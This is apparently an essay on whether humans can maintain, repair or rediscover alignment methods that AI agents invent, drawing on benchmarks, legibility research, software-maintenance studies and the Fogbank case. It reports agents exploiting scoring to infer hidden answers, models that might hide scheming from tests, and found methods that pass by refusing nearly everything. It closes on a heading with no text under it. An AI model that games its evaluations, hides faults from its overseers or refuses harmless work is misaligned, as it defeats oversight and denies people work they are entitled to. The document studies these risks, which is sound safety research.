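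However, corrigibility helps less than it might seem to. Greenblatt calls an AI corrigible if it follows the orders of a particular group of people, is honest with them and doesn't interfere with their ability to change it. If those people couldn't understand the alignment method, they could order a different repair but wouldn't know when they needed one. They would rely on the AI to notice and report its own mistakes. An honest AI would report the mistakes it noticed, but Dai worried about AIs that mistake their own bad solutions for good ones.

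Greenblatt doesn't want people to rely on opaque methods from the start. He thinks tests of the first AIs to take over the work will be too limited to give much assurance, so developers should prefer methods they understand, or at least have some prior reason to expect to work. He therefore agrees with the supporters of human repair about the first generation, but disagrees with them about the methods this generation would go on to invent.

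### Whether the basin is real

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen (2025) thinks that the basin gives developers false comfort. He compares them to someone who builds a new kind of cargo ship and can test it only on a lake, but has to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builder fixes the leaks and drag that the first tests reveal. Soon the ship does perfectly on the lake, but the builder still has to work out what the ocean will do to it. A shipbuilder can estimate the force of the waves and test the strength of each part. Gillen argues that AI developers have no comparable theory, so they will fix the faults they can see and then "run out of fuel".

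For a corrigible AI, the ocean is the situation after it has helped run ten large research projects. By then it has improved itself, thought hard about its own motives, and gained new options. Gillen illustrates the risk with people, who may act on a desire they never thought about until it came within reach, or drop habits that pleased their parents and teachers after examining them carefully. An AI with flaws like these could pass all the early tests without faking anything. It couldn't reliably warn its developers either, because it too would be guessing about how it would change. If the developers did see signs of a fault, training the AI to stop showing them might only hide the fault, as Yudkowsky also warns.

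This contradicts Greenblatt's explicit assumption that, if nobody is faking or tampering, ordinary changes of circumstance are unlikely to make good behavioural tests highly misleading. The disagreement matters a great deal for upkeep, because a maintainer does its most important work just after circumstances have changed.

A commenter on Gillen's essay asked why an AI couldn't notice itself starting to change and alert its developers while it still wanted their help. Gillen agreed that this was possible, but thought most such changes would be quick, because when people realise they don't endorse a habit, the realisation usually comes at once. The commenter replied that people often keep a habit long after they stop endorsing it, and tend to lose their religion in stages. Gillen accepted religion as a decent comparison and granted that catching the change partway can sometimes work. A second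 commenter was less worried about running out of fuel, because a more capable AI could do more of the work of correcting itself. That would help only if the AI still wanted to be corrected.

Gillen concludes that this path is "near guaranteed to fail", which is more than his argument supports. He imagines faults that the tests would miss and roughly estimates how likely they are, and he admits that this exercise could exaggerate the risk. He does show that developers can't yet tell whether a given AI is in the basin, and the same uncertainty applies to Greenblatt's 90%. The one good outcome Gillen can see is that the engineers or their AIs might realise they aren't good enough at finding faults, and push for a pause and for AI designs that people can understand. A wise enough maintainer might advise this, though Greenblatt warns that a company might not take the advice.

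### Whether models are good judges of research

A more immediate problem for Clymer's capability condition is that an AI maintaining alignment methods has to decide which repairs are worth trying, and current models seem poor at judging alignment research.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten safety researchers to score 135 research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal well above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs.

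Guessing would score 50% on average, but with only 92 pairs it would often score anywhere from 40% to 60%. Fable 5 was therefore only just better than chance, and no other model was clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

The human score should also be read with caution, because the test covers the cases that experts find clearest. Before the discussions, and before Baig and colleagues removed the less confident judgements, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, little better than chance. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

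Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. The models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its question, although the instructions said not to focus on that. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it must have done much worse than chance on the other 18. Models also changed their preferences when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with humans.

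A defender of deference could add that the test measures agreement with human researchers, and that an AI with a better understanding of alignment would sometimes disagree with them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that this explains the low scores. It compares more than 90,000 proposals by six models with papers that researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The models often chose similar topics but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI thought the AI proposals were less likely to succeed than the human papers, and gave the worst ratings to AI ideas that didn't appear in any human paper. These experts were human too, so they may have undervalued ideas that were merely unfamiliar.

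Models do much better when they can run experiments and learn from the results. *TasteVal* (2026), by P-Zero Research, set eight open-ended problems in AI research and measured how much computing power people and models needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert, at about a thirtieth of the average cost. The estimate is uncertain because there were so few problems, but even the low end of the range, 1.15, puts the model slightly ahead.

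The difference fits Carlsmith's expectations. He is more hopeful about automating research that people can check by experiment than research they can check only by thinking about it, and he suggests using the first kind to develop better ways of judging the second. Maintaining an alignment method requires both kinds. If deception rises from 1% to 6% after an upgrade, an AI that is good at experiments could probably find the faulty components faster than a human team. But someone also has to ask whether the deception test still measures deception, which is harder to settle by experiment.

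Greenblatt's demand for wisdom is largely about questions like this, and greater intelligence doesn't guarantee wisdom. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of GPT-6.2 Astra, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the model as very intelligent but "very low" in wisdom. He finds it very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not that work is what the user wanted. A maintainer with this habit might bring the deception score back down to 1% without reducing the deception itself.

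## The view that dependence can be limited by what is demanded of the method

A developer has the most freedom before it adopts a method, because it can still reject it. Those who favour a middle course would accept methods from AI at this stage, including some that people only partly understand, as long as the developer could later stop relying on the AI that made them. This would not require people to understand every method well enough to repair it, or the AI to be trustworthy enough to do every repair. The proposals come from separate papers, most of them about other problems, and nobody has yet tried them together on alignment methods.

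### Explanations people can use

The most obvious demand is an explanation. Wen and colleagues suggested training research agents to be legible. An earlier experiment at OpenAI shows how this could work. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large language model, the prover, to solve grade-school maths problems in a way that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check.

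The prover earned reward in its helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its sneaky role for wrong solutions that convinced it. At the start of each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, using the known answers, so that it learned to detect wrong solutions made to look correct. Ideally, the game ends with a verifier that accepts all the helpful prover's correct solutions and that no sneaky prover can fool.

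The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When a model was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions became hard to follow, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and more of them were correct. But the helpful prover still got fewer answers right than the model trained only for correctness, a loss called the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026) give the figures as 60% and 80% in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*.

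The size of the verifier also mattered. The game worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but with a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out badly chosen settings as the cause, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the prover's solutions. If so, this kind of training may stop helping once AI is far enough ahead of the people it is meant to inform.

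Kim and Lee avoided most of the loss in accuracy. They first trained a solver only for accuracy, then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's work in a form the verifier could check. The translator got 56.9% of answers right, compared with 57.0% for the solver and 22.3% for a model trained on their version of the older game. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to follow. The translator only has to keep the solver's answer, so its explanation may have little to do with how the solver reached that answer.

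In maths, it hardly matters how the model found an answer, because a valid derivation proves it. But an explanation of an alignment method is a claim about cause and effect. If the explanation is false, the method may still work, but anyone who uses the explanation to repair the method will look for the fault in the wrong place.

### Explanations that convince but are wrong

People have misunderstood why their own methods work. Batch normalization, which controls the average and spread of the signals passing between a neural network's layers, was a major advance in training. Most researchers thought it worked by keeping those signals stable as the network learned. *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) found no apparent link between this stability and the gain in performance. Batch normalization seemed to help by making the training problem smoother, and several other techniques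 had a similar or stronger effect. An engineer looking for a substitute could have overlooked those techniques if they believed the old explanation.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a more recent puzzle, from experiments in which researchers trained a maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with random rewards. Its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correct answers. Other families of models improved little or got worse. One possible explanation is that the training algorithm strengthened a useful habit the model already had. Another, which *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues for, is that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for more than half of them, against 3.8% for a Llama model. A third is that stronger models benefit from random rewards in general.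 All three sound reasonable, but a developer would expect random rewards to work in different places depending on which one is right.

Even a detailed and readable account may not show which parts of it matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, studied the written reasoning of small models solving maths problems. They restarted the model many times from each step to measure how much that step changed its chance of reaching the same answer. In one solution, the first of two almost identical remarks about checking for an error changed nothing, while the second raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. AI judges reading the text were only partly able to pick out the important steps, and even a specially trained judge did poorly when the final answer was correct.

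Rewarding an AI for convincing explanations could make the problem worse. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, its accuracy in early rounds eventually fell below 20%, although later verifiers were harder to fool. The full game avoids this because the researchers have the right answers, but nobody has a known right answer for why an alignment method works.

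The results of changing the method could partly take its place. A developer could give the explanation to a team with no access to the originating system, give only the recipe to an equally skilled team, and ask both to adapt the method to a different model. In the earlier example of a method with 20 components, a team without an explanation needed 210 runs to find two that clashed. The explanation is useful if a team that has it needs only five runs, but if that team also needs about 200, the explanation reads well without helping. This test is close to Naur's standard for understanding a program.

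*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) applies a related idea to the inside of a model. In a network whose parts are designed to have stated meanings, people can edit a concept in one unit that would otherwise be spread across 562. Editing the unit also tests its label, because the model's behaviour should change as the label predicts if the label is correct.

A test of this kind is much more demanding than Chen and colleagues' requirement that agents write a mini-paper matching their code, since a paper can describe the code accurately and still be wrong about why the method works. But the test covers only the changes someone thinks to try, so a false explanation could pass if it happened to lead to good advice about all of them.

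### Condensing the research

Good explanations are of limited use if there are too many to read. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an AI picked out the most important papers, people would have to trust its choice. They instead propose "compactification", in which an agent would periodically produce a few new pieces of research designed to capture the findings of a large body of work. A separate agent would read only these and try to predict the conclusions of the original studies. More accurate predictions would earn a higher score, which developers could train agents to improve.

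Suppose AI agents have run 1,000 experiments on whether various changes to a training method reduce deception. A separate agent that knows only the designs predicts 60% of the results correctly. After reading five new papers, it predicts 90%. The papers evidently contain much of what the experiments found, and a human team can study five papers properly. The team would also have fewer overlapping pieces of evidence to weigh. It would be a serious mistake, for instance, to count ten papers as ten independent reasons for confidence if they all rely on the same assumption about how models behave.

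The score has weaknesses. It measures how well the papers predict the original conclusions, which may be wrong. If all 1,000 experiments used a faulty deception test, a perfect summary would reproduce the fault. The score also gives little weight to rare exceptions. If ten of the experiments revealed a dangerous side effect, papers that left it out could still score 99%. And an AI might predict the conclusions very well from papers that no human could follow.

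Some of this looks fixable. Developers could give extra weight to surprising results, use people or much weaker models as readers, and ask for predictions about experiments nobody has run. Success on new experiments would suggest that the papers contained something like a theory of the method. Bowkis and colleagues list compactification among their ideas for future research, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

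### Searching again instead of repairing

When a method stops working, people may not need to understand it if they can cheaply find another. The August experiments suggest that this is already practical for some faults. Chen and colleagues set five agents to work on each alignment failure for up to 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each. The AI labour for a full search therefore cost at most

5 × 48 × $4 = $960,

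not counting the computers used for training. Wen and colleagues' search in April was more expensive, at roughly $18,000 including computing. When Claude Sonnet 5 worked on the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, it tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best brought the model's alignment score to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

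A developer could repeat such a search for every new model and throw the old method away. This would remove much of the need for a maintainer, because any AI good enough at searching could find the next method. It would also avoid the difficulty of repairing a method without a theory.

This approach depends on how well the tests measure the intended behavior. In one search, Chen and colleagues used a single test of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that test. It closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second test of the same failure and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. In searches that used a single test of harmful requests, some methods scored well by making the model refuse almost everything, including harmless requests.

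Using several tests at once gave much better results, but people had to choose and inspect those tests, and they will need new ones as models outgrow them. Side effects are also easy to miss. In all ten main searches, the winning method made the model somewhat worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them. These methods passed the check for lost abilities because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

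The agents may also exploit the scoring. In the April experiment, some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. None of the researchers had foreseen this or the other tricks they caught, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Wen and colleagues concluded that designing evaluations is replacing having and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research.

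*Automation collapse* goes further, concluding that if developers check an AI-made method only by its results, people still have to argue that the tests would catch an unsafe model, and that argument needs as much scrutiny as one for a method humans wrote. People then need to understand the tests instead of the method. That works well for sycophancy but poorly for scheming, which a model could hide during tests.

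Repeated searches may also become slow. The methods in the August study trained for about 30 minutes each, and a typical search scored roughly 150 of them. Some failures may appear only when an AI has worked independently for days. If each trial took three days, five agents running one trial at a time would need

150 × 3 / 5 = 90 days,

by which time a newer model might have arrived.

### Keeping a method people understand

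If a new search fails or people stop trusting the tests, the developer could return to an older method that people understand. The developer would need to have kept that method working and saved a copy of the model it was designed for.

If the old method still works on the new model, the developer gives up only the improvement in behaviour. Anthropic reported that its agents closed 85% of the gap to perfect performance on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. If a model deceived users in 40% of test conversations, the agents' method would reduce that to 6% and the humans' method to 32%. This comparison probably overstates what the developer would give up, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas a fallback would have had years of refinement. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic's usual training even did better than the method its agent found.

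If the old method fails on the new model, the developer must go back to the old model too and lose the new one's additional capabilities. Bowkis and colleagues think developers can currently test alignment solutions reliably only on models weaker than humans. A fallback that people have good reason to trust may therefore come with a model that can't do much of the work its users now expect. People would have to do that work themselves or leave it undone. The loss grows with each generation of models unless people understand newer methods and update the fallback.

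One way to keep the fallback closer to the frontier is to look for simpler versions of automated methods. *Automation collapse* gives the example of a research agent that designs its own situations to tempt a model into misbehaving. Developers might replace it with a model trained only to rewrite situations until another model misbehaves. People would set the overall structure, which would make the method easier to analyse, and the job might need only a weaker AI that is less likely to be misaligned. The post argues that such versions are worth looking for, though its author says in the comments that they may not always exist.

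### Whether careful developers would fall behind

Supporters of handing upkeep to AI can object that all these terms take time or reduce performance, and that developers who accept them will lose to those who don't. The legibility tax partly supports this objection. For an alignment method, the tax would also include some loss of safety. If the best method people can understand closes 60% of a deception gap and an opaque one closes 80%, a developer that insists on understanding its method will release a more deceptive model than one that uses the opaque method.

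The measured drawbacks are not always large, though. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, restored 56.3% of the clarity a model's written reasoning had lost when they trained it to be brief, while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. The model's performance held steady or improved on the two tests they checked. Better alignment methods don't have to be more complicated either. In the later part of the April search, Wen and colleagues saw scores keep rising while the complexity of the ideas barely changed. Even in August, when complexity did rise, the more complex methods had little or no advantage over simpler ones from the same stage of a search.

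These results come from methods that people could still understand, so they don't show how large the tax would be if the best methods were opaque. A developer could limit the tax by demanding more of a method when its failure would be more dangerous. It might accept an unexplained method for reducing sycophancy, where it can measure failures and look for another method, but require a tested explanation for any method meant to prevent scheming. Good explanations would also be hardest to get for methods meant to prevent scheming, and a rival that didn't wait for one would gain the most time there.

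## Whether people can repair, extend or rediscover what an AI made

Nobody has yet tested how a team copes with an opaque alignment method after losing the AI that produced it. The nearest tests come from software, where researchers have begun to measure what people can do with code that an AI helped to write. In a few cases in chess and mathematics, people have learned from an AI or improved on its results. The American nuclear weapons programme, in a case that didn't involve AI, lost the knowledge of how to make something it still needed.

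### Extending code that someone else wrote with AI

The largest experiment is fairly reassuring. For *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) recruited 151 people, 95% of them professional developers, to work on a small web application for finding recipes. The first stage produced 76 working versions of a new feature, about half of them written with AI assistants such as GitHub Copilot. In the second stage, 75 new developers were each randomly assigned one of these versions to extend without AI. They took a median of 136 minutes if the earlier developer had used AI and 173 minutes if not. The finished programs scored almost the same on an automated measure of code quality, at 8.49 and 8.44 on a scale from 1 to 10.

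Both differences could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in time runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second stage, but only 75 of the 225 assigned to it submitted a working solution. With 75, they had a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The results also leave out anyone who gave up because the code baffled them. The experiment makes a large loss of maintainability unlikely, but it could have missed a modest one.

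The developers in the study worked between October 2024 and January 2025, and none of those using AI handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. Borg and colleagues say that their results predate the spread of coding agents, and they call for new experiments with such agents. They worry less about the quality of individual files than about the volume of code. One enthusiastic AI user in the first stage added 10,788 lines, mostly comments, tests and a large library, while nobody who worked by hand in that stage added more than 660.

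In this experiment, a person had steered the AI, the result was ordinary, readable Java, and the second developer could work out what each part did. The experiment is therefore good evidence about alignment methods like the sycophancy technique, but poor evidence about a recipe with four hundred unexplained signals.

### Repairing what an AI helped you write

Borg and colleagues measured how strangers cope with the code, but the best person to repair a program is usually its author, who learns how it works by writing it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested how much of this advantage remains when an AI writes the code. Their 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, wrote one short program by hand and another with a chatbot. They then looked for faults the researchers had planted in both programs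 and in a third they had never seen. They found 88.5% of the faults in the code they had written by hand, 80% in the code they had produced with AI and 66.9% in the unseen code.

Using AI therefore reduced these authors' advantage over a stranger by about two-fifths. Strangers also made more false reports. When people marked a fault in unseen code, they were wrong about one time in eight, compared with about one in thirty for programs they had produced themselves. This matters for repair because a maintainer who made the same mistake would change code that already worked.

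On programs this small, AI still saved time overall, cutting about ten minutes from writing and adding half a minute to finding faults. But ten participants admitted that they had checked the AI's code only superficially, and one participant said that once the tests passed, the rest was "a problem for my future self". Some participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with the size of the program.

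Relying on AI seems to most weaken debugging, the skill that repair needs. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 developers two tasks using a Python library that was new to them. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. The scores differed most on debugging questions. Developers without AI had run into more errors while working and had to resolve them, which is probably how they learned.

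Scores varied widely with how people used the AI. Four participants who kept asking it to check and fix their code averaged 24%, the lowest of any group. Two who let it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and their members chose how to work, so the more curious or capable ones may simply have asked better questions.

In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) tested this more directly by having 78 novices build an application for choosing university courses. A third worked by hand, a third used AI freely, and a third could use AI but had to explain each piece of code before adding it. A second AI judged the explanations and rejected any that only restated the code. Sankaranarayanan then took AI away from everyone and broke the part that enrolled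 students, so a course seemed to have been added but vanished when the page reloaded. The participants had 30 minutes to repair it.

| How they built the application | Average building time | Repaired the fault |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 88 minutes | 18 of 26 |
| With AI, no restrictions | 48 minutes | 6 of 26 |
| With AI, explaining each piece | 65 minutes | 16 of 26 |

The useful comparison is between the two AI groups, because the people working by hand had met only 42% of the requirements when time ran out and had a different program to repair. Having to explain the code took people about 16 extra minutes and made them far more likely to repair it. The result probably overstates the size of this effect. The standard prompt asked how the code handled updates to the application's state, and the planted fault was a failure to update that state properly, so people had already practised on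 nearly the same problem.

Even so, the result suggests what developers should require before they adopt a method. An AI's explanation can be convincing and wrong, as the research on legibility showed. Here people had to produce the explanation themselves, and failing to do so exposed a gap in their understanding while the AI was still available. An alignment team could do the same by refusing to adopt a method until one of its members could explain, without help, why it worked. Nobody could pass that test for an opaque method, so a team that applied it would never adopt one by accident.

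### Code that agents write alone

Later studies have looked at coding agents, which Borg and colleagues did not cover. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested students on a game they had built, asking them, among other things, what certain pieces of their code were for and what would happen if the code changed. Coding agents made the students more productive but reduced their understanding of what they had built.

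Passing upkeep to the agent that wrote the code may not solve this problem, because agents usually do worse at extending their own code than human code, according to Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*. They removed the bodies of certain functions from real software projects, had an agent write them again, and kept only versions that passed the project's existing tests. The agent then had to make a further change, starting from either its own version or the original human one. Across four models and four sets of tasks, agents did worse with their own code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, by as much as 13.1 percentage points.

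Standard complexity measures mostly failed to explain the gap. The clearest signs of trouble were small differences in how the agent's code checked inputs and handled errors. Both versions had passed the same tests, so these differences did no visible harm until someone needed to change the code. People worry about the same pattern in opaque alignment methods, though anyone could read this code.

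The result weakens the assumption that whatever invents a thing is naturally the best at maintaining it, but it is not decisive against AI maintainers. Patel and colleagues ran each combination only once, and their models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind the current ones. The human code may also have been in the models' training data. The study compares agents only with themselves. It did not test how well people could maintain the agents' code, because that would have required recruiting many developers.

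People can and do maintain code that AI agents write, at least when the code is readable and the project is active. Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, followed 508 files that agents had created in 100 popular software projects, and found that people made 83% of the later changes to them. This figure may overstate how much people do unaided, because Sawada and colleagues identified agents by account name, so a repair that an AI wrote and a developer pasted in would be counted as the developer's.

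The agents' files also received only about half as many changes as the human-written ones in their first month, and a smaller share of those changes were bug fixes. That could mean the code was good, but Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may also have left it alone because they found it hard to understand or because nobody was really using it. A long period without changes to an alignment method could have any of these causes, so it may not show that the method is sound.

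Some teams have stopped trying to understand the code their AI agents write. Interviews in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describe developers who hand both diagnosis and repair back to coding agents and rely on tests to check whether the repair worked. When there is a bug, one of them explained, "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it". Critics of opaque methods predict this return to the AI, but here it happened with code that people could in principle have read, because the agents wrote it faster than anyone could keep up.

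When people do keep up with what AI produces, the work tends to fall to a few of them. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu and Poonacha K., 2025) found that after Copilot arrived, the core developers of software projects reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own. Alignment has far fewer experts than software development. If they spend their time checking and repairing AI's work, they will do less of the research that would let them understand it.

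### Learning from a system that knows more

People could understand all this code. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself, is a better stand-in for an AI that has knowledge people lack. Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a later version of which appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2025.

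The researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that corresponded to chess concepts, meaning recurring patterns that influenced how it played. They discarded any concept they couldn't teach to another AI player through examples, and compared AlphaZero's games mathematically with human ones to keep only concepts that seemed new. For each remaining concept, they selected positions that illustrated it. Four of the world's top grandmasters tried some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried positions they hadn't seen. All four did better on the new positions than they had at the start.

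So people can learn at least some of the knowledge that a system acquired without human help. This supports the hope that people could eventually understand many methods that are now opaque. However, the study had only four players and compared each with his or her own earlier performance, so some of the gain could have come from practice. The search also covered only concepts with a simple form inside the network, so the study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's skill couldn't be extracted and taught this way.

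The grandmasters had help that an alignment team might lack. Chess has a clear standard of good play, and AlphaZero could show them the right move every time. They were also learning from AlphaZero itself, since the concepts came from its network and the model answers were its own. A team that wanted to learn this way would need access to the AI's internals, and would have to start while it still had the AI and before anything broke. It would also have to trust the AI's examples, and a scheming model, unlike AlphaZero, might have reason to choose misleading ones.

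A grandmaster might learn from AlphaZero a new idea about when to give up a piece, and solve chess puzzles better as a result, but couldn't use that idea to fix a fault in the network. Similarly, people could learn several things about why an alignment method works and still not know what they need to repair it when it fails.

### Finding a result again

If people can't repair a method, they may still be able to re-derive it. The clearest examples are in mathematics, because a proof or formula shows whether they have succeeded.

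Multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, is among the most common jobs computers do, and mathematicians have long looked for ways to do it with fewer multiplications. The method taught at school needs 125 multiplications for two five-by-five matrices. In October 2022 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaTensor had found a way to do it with 96, two fewer than the previous record, in a simplified arithmetic where one plus one equals zero. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, two mathematicians in Austria, reduced this to 95 by using their own search program to alter AlphaTensor's method step by step.

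In this case, people adapted an AI's work without needing the AI. They needed its recipe, a set of changes guaranteed to keep the recipe correct, and a way to count multiplications. They didn't need to know how AlphaTensor had found the recipe or why 96 multiplications were enough. An opaque alignment method would also give people a recipe, but no changes would be guaranteed to keep it correct, and measuring whether a change improved it would depend on tests that a model might fool.

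The same problem produced a larger result this autumn. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-made method for multiplying very large matrices, and in November a proof that no method can do fundamentally better. For matrices with n rows and columns, the number of steps grows roughly as

n^2.25,

where the best earlier methods had an exponent of about 2.37. Andreas Maier reported in November that outside researchers had already proved the faster method again for themselves. The AI's discovery no longer depends on the AI. If OpenAI deleted the model tomorrow, mathematicians would keep the method and the reasons it works.

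But they started from a published result, and proving a known result again is much easier than finding it. People also can't work out every AI proof so quickly, as the Riemann proof shows.

Would it help merely to know that a solution exists, without seeing it? It should, because it tells people when to keep going. Suppose a team gives a line of research a 10% chance of containing a working method, and each search has a 50% chance of finding the method if it is there. After three failed searches, the chance that there is anything to find has fallen to

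(0.1 × 0.5³) / (0.1 × 0.5³ + 0.9) ≈ 1.4%,

and a sensible team gives up. A team that knows a method exists there reads the same three failures as bad luck, which will happen one time in eight, and pays for a fourth search that has an even chance of success.

Knowing that a solution exists helps people rediscover an alignment method only if the original method really worked. A team can be confident of that if the method reduced sycophancy, which is easy to measure. If it was supposed to remove scheming, the old model may have behaved well because it was still scheming, and the team could spend years looking for a solution that never existed. Even if the method did work on the old model, a team that needs one for a new model can't be sure that a similar solution exists.

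### How the United States relearned Fogbank

Remaking something can take a great deal of work, even with some of the records. Fogbank is the code name of a material in the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by American submarines. Its composition is secret. The United States made it until the 1980s, and around 2000 began planning to refurbish the ageing warheads, which required more Fogbank.

By then the government no longer knew how to make Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the National Nuclear Security Administration had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Although the agency had recognised Fogbank as one of the programme's main risks from the start, relearning how to make it added $69 million to the cost and delayed the programme by at least a year. Officials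 considered a substitute, but they couldn't show with the computer models of the time that it would work as well, and the United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. Developers who can't safely test a dangerous AI would have similar trouble showing that a replacement for a lost alignment method was good enough.

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the warhead, gave its own account the same year. The new production line followed the historical process as closely as anyone could reconstruct it, but the material sometimes came out wrong. The engineers eventually found that modern cleaning removed an impurity from one ingredient, and that Fogbank depended on this impurity. The original makers hadn't known this, and their specifications set only an upper limit on the impurity.

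Fuller records would therefore not have solved the problem, and bringing back the original team probably would not have either, because the team was mistaken about what its working process depended on. An AI that finds an alignment method by trial and error could easily make the same mistake. It might, for example, list the filters it applied to the training data without knowing that the method relied on some oddity the filters happened to leave in. If the next model's developers cleaned their data more thoroughly, the method would fail, and neither they nor the AI would know why.

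The engineers did find the cause, and the production process now includes a controlled amount of the missing chemical. They ended up with a better theory of Fogbank than its inventors had. If the comparison between a program and a material holds, this counts against Naur's claim that nobody can revive a dead program from its documents alone. It helped that the engineers could check whether each batch had come out right, that Fogbank didn't change while they studied it, and that the existing warheads kept working in the meantime. A year's delay was embarrassing but tolerable, whereas in AI several new generations of models can arrive in a year.

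### What people can manage without the AI

People can repair and extend what an AI made when they can read it. Experiments give different results on how much harder AI-written code is to work on than human-written code, and the difficulty seems to depend more on whether people tried to understand the code than on who wrote it. All the alignment methods published so far are legible, and there is little sign that humans are losing the ability to maintain or adapt them. The greater danger is that people will stop reading them because the tests pass.

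Very little of this applies to opaque methods. Almost every successful repair in these studies began with someone reading the code and forming an idea of what it was meant to do. A team that can't do that has to switch components off one at a time. Such work can succeed and even lead to understanding, as it did for the Fogbank engineers, but they had a stable problem and several years. Adapting an opaque method looks harder still. Kauers and Moosbauer managed something like it only because they could tell mathematically which changes were safe.

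Re-deriving a method that nobody understands is more feasible than repairing or extending it, because re-derivation requires a reliable way to recognise success rather than an understanding of the original. Mathematicians have an excellent way to recognise success. Alignment researchers have a fairly good one for sycophancy and similar faults, where their AI agents can already find new methods in days, but they have nothing comparable for scheming. A team that lost an opaque method against scheming might well produce another candidate and have no way to tell whether it had found the method again.

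## Whether AI-made alignment methods survive a change of model

How hard a method is to repair matters only if methods break. Researchers have moved a few AI-made methods to new tasks and new models, with results ranging from almost complete success to no measurable effect. People could read all of these methods, so the tests are evidence of how often methods break, but they provide little evidence of how hard an opaque one would be to fix.

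### The task in Anthropic's April experiment

The task that Wen and colleagues gave their nine agents stands in for a future in which people supervise AI smarter than themselves. A small, weak model plays the part of the human supervisor. It labels examples, often wrongly, and the agents must use its labels to train a stronger model. The task and its score, "performance gap recovered" (PGR), come from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023):

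PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Here "teacher" is the weak model's own accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training with the weak model's help, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 missing points, so its PGR is 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

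The agents mostly worked on a task in which the models had to pick the better of two chat responses. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

A score this high may depend on the two models being fairly close in ability. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that with the basic version of this kind of training, the share recovered falls steadily as the supervisor gets weaker relative to the student. The gap between a person and a superhuman AI, which matters most for alignment, could be far wider.

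### Moving the methods to mathematics and coding

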